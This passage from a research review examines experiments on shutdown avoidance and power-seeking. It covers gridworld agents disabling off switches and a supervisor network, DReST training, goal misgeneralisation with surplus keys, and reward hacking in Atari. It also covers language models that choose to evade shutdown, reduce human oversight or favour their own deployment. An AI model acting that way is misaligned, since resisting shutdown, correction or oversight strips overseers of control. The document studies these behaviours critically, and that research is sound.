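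where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of the i-th auxiliary reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and the sums cover all the auxiliary reward functions. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty a proportion of the agent's total ability, so it does not depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

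One of the five test levels, Correction, has an off switch that ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it by touching it. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, but it cannot get there without disabling the switch. A hidden score subtracts 2 for disabling it, so the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and let the episode end.

An ordinary Q-learning agent, which stores its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network, disabled the switch, the only behaviour that earns any reward in this level.

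The first version of AUP also used tables. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent learned their values over 6,000 episodes. With λ at its default of 0.67, this agent disabled the switch too. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then the penalty for ending an episode at the goal exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent never finishes a task by reaching the goal.

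The cause is the comparison with doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch on the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 they used. Doing nothing on the first step is worth almost as much, because the auxiliary value is the return the agent would get by pursuing the auxiliary goal from then on, which means disabling the switch on the second step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250.

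Turner and colleagues fixed this with an agent that plans nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the level. It compares taking an action and then doing nothing for the remaining steps with doing nothing throughout. In the first case the agent is still running at the end, and in the second it is off, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty. This agent left the switch alone and also got the best outcome in the other four levels. They then changed one design choice at a time:

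| Agent | Off switch | Failures in the other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with planning | Left alone | None |
| AUP without planning | Disabled | None |
| AUP that penalises only losses of ability | Disabled | None |
| AUP that compares with the starting state | Disabled | Stops a pallet that was already moving |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Left alone | Rescues a vase, then puts it back on the conveyor belt |
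| Relative reachability | Disabled | Also puts the vase back |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Disabled | Pushes a crate into a corner; bumps into a person |

Relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It fails to stop the agent from disabling the off switch, for the same reason as the version of AUP that penalises only losses. Staying on does not reduce the agent's abilities, so a penalty on losses gives it no reason to accept being switched off. To discourage the agent from disabling the switch, the penalty must cover gains in ability relative to what would have happened otherwise.

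Random auxiliary functions worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different reward functions tend to rise and fall together, since shutdown reduces an agent's ability to pursue almost any of them. This is close to the later theorems, but the off-switch level is weak evidence for it. The auxiliary rewards were never negative and a finished episode had zero value, so staying on had a higher value under every auxiliary function, whatever the layout. The agent that passed was also an exact planner with learned auxiliary values, not a trained network. Turner later applied the same penalty to neural networks in SafeLife, a game with procedurally generated levels.

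### Choosing how long to run

AUP makes the agent passive when someone is about to switch it off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to make agents indifferent to how long they run. In their main gridworld, an episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent can collect the 3 only if it presses the button; otherwise the best it can collect is the 2.

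They trained ten ordinary agents with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Each agent's policy was a table of probabilities. Each agent played 131,072 episodes, and its only reward was the value of the coins it collected. The agents learned to press the button with a probability close to 1 and then collect the coin worth 3.

Another ten agents received a modified reward, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays a series of episodes in the same gridworld and receives less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. In the i-th episode of the series, a coin worth c gives

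0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in an episode of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short episode and the best long one equally rewarding.

Suppose a series has two episodes, the agent always collects the best available coin, and there is no discounting within episodes. The first episode gives a reward of 1. In the second, repeating the same length gives about 0.95 and switching gives about 1.05. An agent that always presses the button earns about 1.95. An agent that presses it with probability 0.5 in each episode repeats a length half the time and averages about 2.00. Alternating would earn more, but the agent cannot tell which episode of the series it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for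 this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible given the length.

They measure the two parts separately. *Usefulness* is the coin value the agent collects as a fraction of what is available in an episode of the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The ordinary agents scored 0.936 for usefulness and 0.199 for neutrality, and the DReST agents scored 0.900 and 0.995. A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.995 to a split of about 46% to 54%.

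DReST agents still delay shutdown in about half of their episodes, by design. Thornley and colleagues do not want an agent that never delays shutdown, because a more advanced agent that preferred short episodes might misbehave to get itself switched off. They argue that an agent that chooses between episode lengths at random will not accept a loss to change its chances of being shut down, because that would be like deciding to flip a coin and then paying someone to bias it. This argument requires further assumptions, which they defend but describe as somewhat speculative. Their gridworlds do not test it, because every choice in them has a deterministic outcome.

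Dividing by m could be a problem outside a gridworld, where nobody knows the most an agent could collect. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents without this division in a second gridworld, with one coin worth 1 and another worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still picks the less common length about 11% of the time.

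Results with neural networks were less clear. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained networks with PPO and A2C on 976 gridworlds of up to 5 × 5 cells and tested them on 200 others with new designs. They did five training runs of 100 million steps for each condition.

| Agents | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, one gridworld (Thornley and colleagues) | Coins | 0.936 | 0.199 |
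| | DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| PPO networks, unseen gridworlds (Cullen and colleagues) | Coins | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C networks, unseen gridworlds (Cullen and colleagues) | Coins | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary networks did better than the DReST networks on the training gridworlds but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from overfitting.

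A neutrality of zero means that a network always chooses the same length in a given gridworld, but that length could be the shorter one, so the scores do not show how often the ordinary networks delayed shutdown. The button-press rate on the 200 test gridworlds would show this, but Cullen and colleagues do not report it in their main results.

They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on descriptions of similar gridworlds with five possible courses of action. The model trained on coins alone pressed the button in all 1,000 test scenarios, and the DReST model pressed it in 436. In another 100 scenarios, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The coins-only model did so in 91% of them and the DReST model in 47%. The theory predicts that an agent that was neutral in the intended sense would never do so, because the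 option that kept the oversight gave more reward for each episode length.

Both groups say DReST only slightly reduces performance, because the agents learn to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary agents in gridworlds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that methods developed to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure performance. An agent that skips the button half the time in the first gridworld collects an average of 2.5 per episode, compared with almost 3 for an ordinary agent. The usefulness metric leaves out this loss because it compares each episode only with others of the same length. Both groups acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

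### Switching off the supervisor

In the experiments above, the agent interferes with a switch or a timer, whereas in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), an agent can switch off its supervisor. The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should care about people as a mother cares about her child. Balogh reverses the roles, so that a "mother" network raises a "child" network to look after others.

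When nobody in the child's world is waiting for water, a request for it arrives on each step with probability p = 0.5, and the child has two steps to serve it. The child earns a reward of R for serving a request and r for each step it spends on its own task. If it proposes something harmful, such as ignoring a request that is due, the mother intervenes and the child's episode ends. The child can also spend one step disabling the mother, after which it can work on its own task forever.

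Balogh gives the threshold below which disabling her pays as

R/r = γ³p/(1 − γ + γp)

which is 0.8165 at γ = 0.95. The formula follows from comparing two costs, both measured against a child that could always do its own task:

1. Disabling the mother costs the child one step of its own task, which is r.
2. Serving a request that is due costs r − R, because the child earns R instead of r on that step.
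3. The next request can fall due three steps later at the earliest. It takes a step to finish serving, a new request then has to arrive, and the child does its own task for one more step before serving it. The chance that this happens at once is p, and each further step of waiting multiplies the value by γ(1 − p). Summing over all possible waits gives γ³p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), or 0.8165.
4. Each request therefore weighs 0.8165 times as much as the one before. The total cost of serving them all is (r − R)/(1 − 0.8165), or about 5.45 × (r − R).
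5. The child does better by disabling the mother if this is more than r, which is true whenever R is less than 0.8165 × r.

If the token is worth 3, the threshold is r = 3.67. The threshold also rises as the child becomes more far-sighted. As γ approaches 1, the ratio approaches 1, so disabling the supervisor is worthwhile even if helping others has only a small net cost.

Balogh trained networks with r = 6 and R = 3, a ratio of 0.5. The training used exact gradients computed from a model of the world, so the networks did not have to discover the off switch by trial and error. In conditions where the mother ended the child's episode after a mistake, all five networks frequently disabled her. In other conditions, where she corrected the mistake and served the request herself, the probability of disabling her was zero to two decimal places. Balogh explains that those children had not learned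 to care about anyone and left the mother on because she did the work for them.

The first result agrees with the derivation, but a ratio of 0.5 is too far below 0.8165 to test that value. Training networks at r = 3.5 and r = 3.9, on either side of the threshold, would be a better test. The second result shows how much the supervisor's method matters, because the two kinds of children had the same task, rewards and off switch, and differed only in how the mother responded to mistakes.

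Balogh's full method includes a veto that stops the child from harming the people it serves, however large its own reward becomes. The veto does not cover the mother, which Balogh treats as a limit of the method.

### How the reward and layout decide the result

In each of these gridworlds, the designer chose rewards that an agent could collect only, or more easily, by continuing to run. Small changes can remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. If an interruption in Leike and colleagues' warehouse ended the episode instead of trapping the agent, and the goal were worth 5 instead of 50, the button route would earn −7 and the direct route would earn −5 or better on average, so an optimal agent would not press the button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case in which shutdown earns zero and every other state earns a negative reward,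 so an optimal agent shuts itself down as soon as it can.

Thornley has proved a more general result, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects when the shutdown button is not pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button is pressed. So when an agent disables an off switch, we mostly learn which outcome its reward favours, and in these gridworlds the designer decided that in advance.

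The theorems, by contrast, are about the proportion of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown. Measuring this proportion in the warehouse might give a different answer from the experiments with a single reward. Suppose every cell has its own random reward, the agent is very patient, and the episode has no time limit. The agent will press the button only if the best cell is beyond the interruption tile, so the share of reward functions that favour pressing it equals the share of cells on the far side. If few cells are on that side, most agents will avoid the tile, as the theorems predict, but they will do it by staying out of the corridor, without touching the off switch.

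Cullen and colleagues' test set comes closest to sampling different goals, because the positions and values of the coins vary across its gridworlds. But no coin has a negative value and nothing happens after shutdown, so extra time can only help, apart from the detour to the button and any discounting. Counting button presses across those gridworlds would measure how often trained networks press the button to gain time. A test of the theorems would also need rewards that sometimes make it better to stop.

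## Tests in procedurally generated levels

An agent trained in a single maze can memorise a sequence of moves, so its success there is weak evidence about what it is pursuing. Researchers can rule out memorisation with procedural generation, in which a program builds new levels from random numbers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the example of a small maze where the goal stays in the same square throughout training. An agent that memorised one route gets stuck when it starts from somewhere else, while one that learned to head for that square reaches it from any start and keeps going there after the goal has moved. They call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its training reward.

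Varied levels force an agent to learn general skills, but they cannot show which of two goals it has learned if both fit every level, as in the earlier CoinRun example. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

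Two experiments with procedurally generated levels are relevant to instrumental convergence, though neither was designed to test the power-seeking theorems. In SafeLife, researchers penalised agents for changes in their ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. In Keys and Chests, an agent collected more keys than it could use.

### Side effects in SafeLife

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turns this into a game by adding an agent that can move around, push crates, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. No cells are born or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought attainable utility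 preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner and colleagues had tested in gridworlds, needed more research before it could work in an environment this large.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earns reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked squares, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

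In the gridworlds, every state had its own random auxiliary reward. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could not learn a reward of that kind. Turner and colleagues generated one in a different way:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder learns to compress each of the resulting screens to a single number. That number is the auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.
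3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new PPO agent trains on the task reward minus λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, where Q is the second network's estimate and ∅ is doing nothing. The weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes large.

This reward is random only because it depends on random exploration and the autoencoder's starting weights. Another version of the agent replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, which is closer to an arbitrary goal.

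The table compares the penalised agents with an ordinary PPO agent, whose scores count as 100%.

| Task | Side effects, autoencoder goal | Task reward, autoencoder goal | Side effects, random-pixel goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy | 28% | Above 100% | Slightly below 100% |
| Grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Below 100% | A little above 63% |
| Grey cells, with random spawners | 39% | 111% | 52% |
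| Removing red cells | About 75% | About 100% | About 100% |

Turner and colleagues also trained an agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused few side effects in the three tasks where little changes unless the agent acts, although it earned less reward than the autoencoder version. In the remaining task, devices called spawners create yellow cells at random, so the level changes whatever the agent does. The agent wandered in this task and usually earned no reward.

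AUP avoids this problem because it gives only a small penalty for changes that the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, its attainable value for any reward between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At the γ of 0.97 they used, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 9 for one that takes ten, and 33 for a permanent change. The same γ means that the penalty gives little weight to distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps only 5% of its value, and episodes in one task lasted hundreds of steps.

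### One random goal or several

Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, because adding more had helped in the gridworlds. They had no explanation, but the design of the comparison suggests one. They built the auxiliary rewards from the autoencoder's output, which was a single number even when they used four or eight rewards, so those rewards apparently all represented the same goal, perhaps on different scales, with a separately trained network for each. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about whether adding different goals would help.

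The researchers also varied the number of levels. In the main experiment, they trained and tested each agent on the same eight generated levels, so it could have memorised them. When every episode took place in a new level, a version with a 16-number autoencoder still reduced side effects without losing reward. This is the best evidence that the method does not depend on memorised levels, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On the easy task, the default agent caused 28% of the ordinary agent's side effects in the main experiment but just over half in this one, and results seem to depend on which levels the program generates.

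In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner hopes that an AUP agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one. This requires the attainable values of different goals to rise and fall together, as the gridworld results had suggested. The SafeLife results support the idea, because a penalty based on a single goal that nobody had chosen protected patterns that the task reward ignored. The attainable value of a single goal can therefore indicate lost options, even in an environment where POWER is too hard to compute because of its size.

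The support is indirect, because Turner and colleagues suspected that values were correlated across goals but did not measure this, and the penalty is not specific to losses. The autoencoder's goal is also not a typical draw from a reward distribution, because it depends on whatever best distinguishes one screen from another, which may well include the living patterns. The random-pixel goal is a fairer test, and it made a large difference in one or two of the four tasks.

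The experiment is not evidence that trained agents seek power. The ordinary PPO agents damaged the green patterns because their reward did not penalize the damage, and the side-effect score did not measure whether the agents gained or kept options for themselves.

### Surplus keys

Keys and Chests is a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. Langosco and colleagues built it from Heist, a procedurally generated game in the Procgen collection. The agent picks up keys by walking over them. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key and earns a reward. Keys alone earn no reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

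In the test levels, the trained PPO network took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is holding. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour and show that reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but they do not count the surplus keys. The lower reward cannot replace a count, because an agent that got lost would also earn less.

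One interpretation is that the agent seeks keys because they are useful for opening chests. If so, it should stop collecting them once it has one for every remaining chest, since further detours only delay its reward. But with the γ of 0.999 used in training, opening a chest 20 steps later reduces its discounted value by only 2%. The agent had also never encountered a surplus key, so it had no chance to learn when to stop.

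Alternatively, the agent may value keys for their own sake because they reliably led to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues favour this interpretation. They describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and suggest that it was easier to learn because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. The agent's interest in pictures of keys fits this interpretation, since the pictures cannot open anything.

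In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level. The researchers also scored the agents on a second reward function that rewards collecting keys for its own sake. In the test levels, agents with ordinary training scored well on this function but poorly on the true reward function, until about 10% of the training levels were rich in keys.

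The agents' pursuit of surplus keys favours the view that they treated keys as ends in themselves. Surplus keys are useless however an agent was trained, so an agent that had learned what keys are for should have ignored them even if key-rich levels were rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why training can leave the mistake in place. If only 1% of levels are rich in keys, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 1% of the average reward available, and imperfect training may never correct such a small loss.

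The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When a program calculated that score exactly, the most flexible version of the method was robust at every rate tested, down to one key-rich level in 100,000. When the method had to estimate the best score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in this game. Agents seldom do well in key-rich levels by chance, so the estimates were too low.

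Saying that the key-collecting agent values keys may overstate what it learned. PPO trains one output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in CoinRun. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent walked through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The key-collecting agent may similarly have a habit of approaching keys that does not match its value estimates.

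### When the reward pays for the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a related problem in which the reward function itself treats means as ends. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the reward that is likely to follow. They consider a faulty reward function of the form

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

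where β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two are confused.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and at each step has a small probability ε of moving to the intermediate state. In the intermediate state, it gets a reward of −1 and can either stay or move to the goal. The goal gives a reward of M and sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.19 per step. The intermediate state's value is nearly as high as the goal's because the goal is one step away. If β is only 0.07, the best policy under the faulty reward function is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward. The loss is this large because the agent can visit the goal only rarely but can stay next to it indefinitely.

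Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in agents from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). These agents had no access to the game score and trained instead on a reward function that a network learned from comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips. To test the learned reward functions, Ibarz and colleagues froze some successful ones and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, because they learned to raise the predicted reward in ways that lowered the true score.

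In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which the researchers think means the learned reward function also rewarded near misses, a fault they regard as separate.

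They argue that such reward functions arise because people comparing two clips prefer the one that seems likely to lead to more reward later, whereas the standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip. They prove that, given enough comparisons between single steps from the same state, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function.

This probably doesn't fully explain the Atari cases, because most of Ibarz and colleagues' comparisons came from a program that judged clips by the true score and did not consider the future. They blame imprecise timing. The method learns only roughly when a reward arrives, and an agent can exploit the error. A clip that shows the agent taking the key may also show the end of the climb, so the method could attribute some of the reward to the ladder. The problem persisted only when the reward function was frozen,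 since the annotator could mark the new behaviour down if comparisons continued during training.

The Atari agents pursued a means as an end, staying with the means and giving up the goal. The key collector partly fits this description. It put off opening chests, but it did open some, and it could not collect keys indefinitely because they ran out. Its training also differed, since the reward in Keys and Chests was correct and given only for opening chests, so the account given by Marklund and colleagues does not apply directly.

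A similar confusion could arise within PPO, which uses its value estimates to decide which actions to reinforce. In training, picking up a key makes a reward more likely, so the estimate should rise and PPO should reinforce the pickup. The agent could then develop a habit of fetching keys even with no error in the reward function. Langosco and colleagues examined value estimates only in CoinRun, so this explanation is a guess.

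Agents can come to pursue survival as an end in the same way. When people labelled clips of Montezuma's Revenge for Ibarz and colleagues, they marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the resulting agent was passive. In the submarine game Seaquest, by contrast, the agents never learned to come up for air. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the agents and replaced it with a small penalty, and the agents gained more by staying down to shoot enemies for longer than they lost from the penalty.

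Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent could come to avoid shutdown without needing to stay on for some further goal. If people want an agent to shut down, a faulty reward function might reward it for each step towards shutting down, and the agent could then collect more reward by never finishing. They did not train an agent to test this thought experiment.

### Why surplus keys are weak evidence for the theorems

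The theorems concern options, and a surplus key gives the agent no useful ones because it does not open a chest. Picking up a key also cannot be undone, so it rules out every ending in which that key is still on the floor.

In a level with ten keys and three chests, the agent can finish with any combination of keys taken and chests opened, as long as it has taken at least as many keys as it has opened chests. There are 8,100 such combinations, and only eight of them include all ten keys. If each combination had its own random reward, and the agent were patient and could walk around any key, it would collect every key about one time in a thousand. On average it would take about five, two more than it needs to open every chest. An agent with a random goal can therefore be expected to collect some surplus keys, but rarely all ten.

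The key collector also had only one training reward, and an optimal agent for that reward would have left the surplus keys alone. The theorems describe agents that pursue their rewards successfully, but this agent pursued its training reward poorly. If it had come to value keys for their own sake, collecting them was its goal rather than a means to one. The result is therefore better evidence that training can turn a useful resource into a goal than it is for the theorems. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across training runs, which suggests that the learning algorithm favours some of the goals that fit its training over others.

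## Reinforcement learning in text environments

Studies of agents in text environments usually measure power-seeking with the kind of labels described earlier. Several experiments use these labels to compare agents trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning, including none. None of these experiments was designed to test the power-seeking theorems, although the most recent one examines the instrumental convergence thesis.

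### Text games

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark to measure how far agents trade ethical behaviour for reward. The benchmark contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a passage and picks an action from a list, and some choices earn points. The paper used GPT-4 as its language model for comparison, so its results are now out of date. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison on ten of the games as a baseline for a new way of steering agents.

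Each scene has labels for four kinds of power: physical impact, money, influence on characters' well-being and social influence. An agent's power score is the total of these labels over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs and rescaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the world, but the labels record the influence a character exerts in a scene, so spending a fortune counts as a large economic impact even though it leaves the character with fewer options.

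Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate network on each game for 50,000 steps, with game points as the reward. They used an algorithm related to DQN that handles games whose actions are phrases. One part of the network encodes the passage and another encodes each available action.

A second set of agents had an "artificial conscience", a method Pan and colleagues introduced in which a language model predicts how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action is. If a prediction passes a threshold, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value during training. For comparison, LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, played the games from a prompt without training on them.

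| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Network trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Network with artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, told to behave morally | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |

The network trained on points had by far the highest power score, as the instrumental convergence thesis would suggest, but its scores varied widely between games. Its averages for the four kinds of power were between 151 and 173, with standard deviations of 144 to 193 across the ten games. Each average is therefore uncertain by roughly 45 to 60 points, almost as much as its distance from the random agent's 100.

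Longer playthroughs may explain part of the gap. The score adds up labels over every scene, so an agent that plays for longer scores higher even if its choices are no more power-seeking. The trained network's totals rose for every label, including those for trespassing and spying, as they would if its playthroughs were longer.

The steering experiments also fit this explanation. Mujtaba and colleagues mixed the network's action probabilities with those of classifiers that recognise particular labels. With the classifiers weighted at 20%, the power score fell from 164 to 103 when they favoured actions without the labels, and to 109 when they favoured actions with them. The share of points dropped to about 19% in both cases. A small disturbance in either direction removed most of the extra power, so the high score probably depended on a few long or unusual playthroughs. Dividing each total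 by the number of scenes would test this.

The artificial conscience removed about 90% of the extra power and reduced points by only 7%. If these figures are reliable, most of the extra power did little to earn points, and the network had picked it up as a side effect, since giving up an instrumental strategy should reduce points substantially.

The LLaMA results are weak evidence about language models in general. The model earned barely more points than random play, so its power score of 101 probably reflects how poorly it played.

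### Versions of the same language model

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The tested model describes what it would do, and a second language model judges whether the answer shows instrumental behaviour.

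Versions of one model make a cleaner comparison than finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning. The open model family Qwen3 has "Instruct" versions, trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" versions, trained further to reason at length before answering. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran InstrumentalEval on both, adding one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One suffix encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour.

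| Qwen3 version | Instrumental answers, encouraging suffix | Instrumental answers, forbidding suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

With the encouraging suffix, the Thinking version gave more instrumental answers than the Instruct version at the smaller size and fewer at the larger. With the forbidding suffix, the two versions differed by one answer at the larger size. The extra training had no consistent visible effect, while changing the suffix moved every version by more than 65 points. Hoscilowicz did not include a neutral prompt, so the experiment does not show how the versions behave without encouragement or prohibition.

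In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between the 30B versions on another test. They asked a model whether to replace a deployed AI system with a slightly better candidate, telling it first that it was the deployed system and then that it was the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favoured keeping the deployed system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it would therefore score highly, even if it had no tendency to preserve itself.

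The rate was 76.6% for the Instruct version and 33.2% for the Thinking version. Migliarini and colleagues link the lower rate to the Thinking version's "RL-based reasoning capabilities". But switching off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, with no change in training, raised its rate by about as much, from 41.6% to 85.6%. In gpt-oss-20b, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut the rate from 69.8% to 37.9%. The Thinking version's lower rate may therefore come from reasoning before it answers, and the comparison cannot separate this effect from the changes reinforcement learning made to the network.

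### One model at sixteen points in training

Following one model through training avoids some of these problems. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from successive stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
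2. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by running its code against tests.

Alparslan and colleagues gave the 76 InstrumentalEval scenarios to 16 checkpoints. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how clearly it showed an intermediate goal that nobody had explicitly requested, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. An answer counted as instrumental if it scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check. A selection of the results:

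| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers, of 76 | Rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 65.8% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 61.8% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
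| RLVR step 1050 | 14 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% | 80.3% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

They describe the rate as rising early and then falling below its starting level. The evidence is stronger for the fall than for the rise. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for the drop in scores, but all are between 0.009 and 0.03.

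Most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began. DPO raised the rate from 25.0% to 38.2%, and it was still 38.2% at step 50 of RLVR. The peak at step 200 is only six answers higher, and the rates at neighbouring checkpoints are close to the DPO level. Since RLVR started from the DPO checkpoint, the simplest reading is that it left the rate roughly unchanged for several hundred steps and then cut it by about two-thirds.

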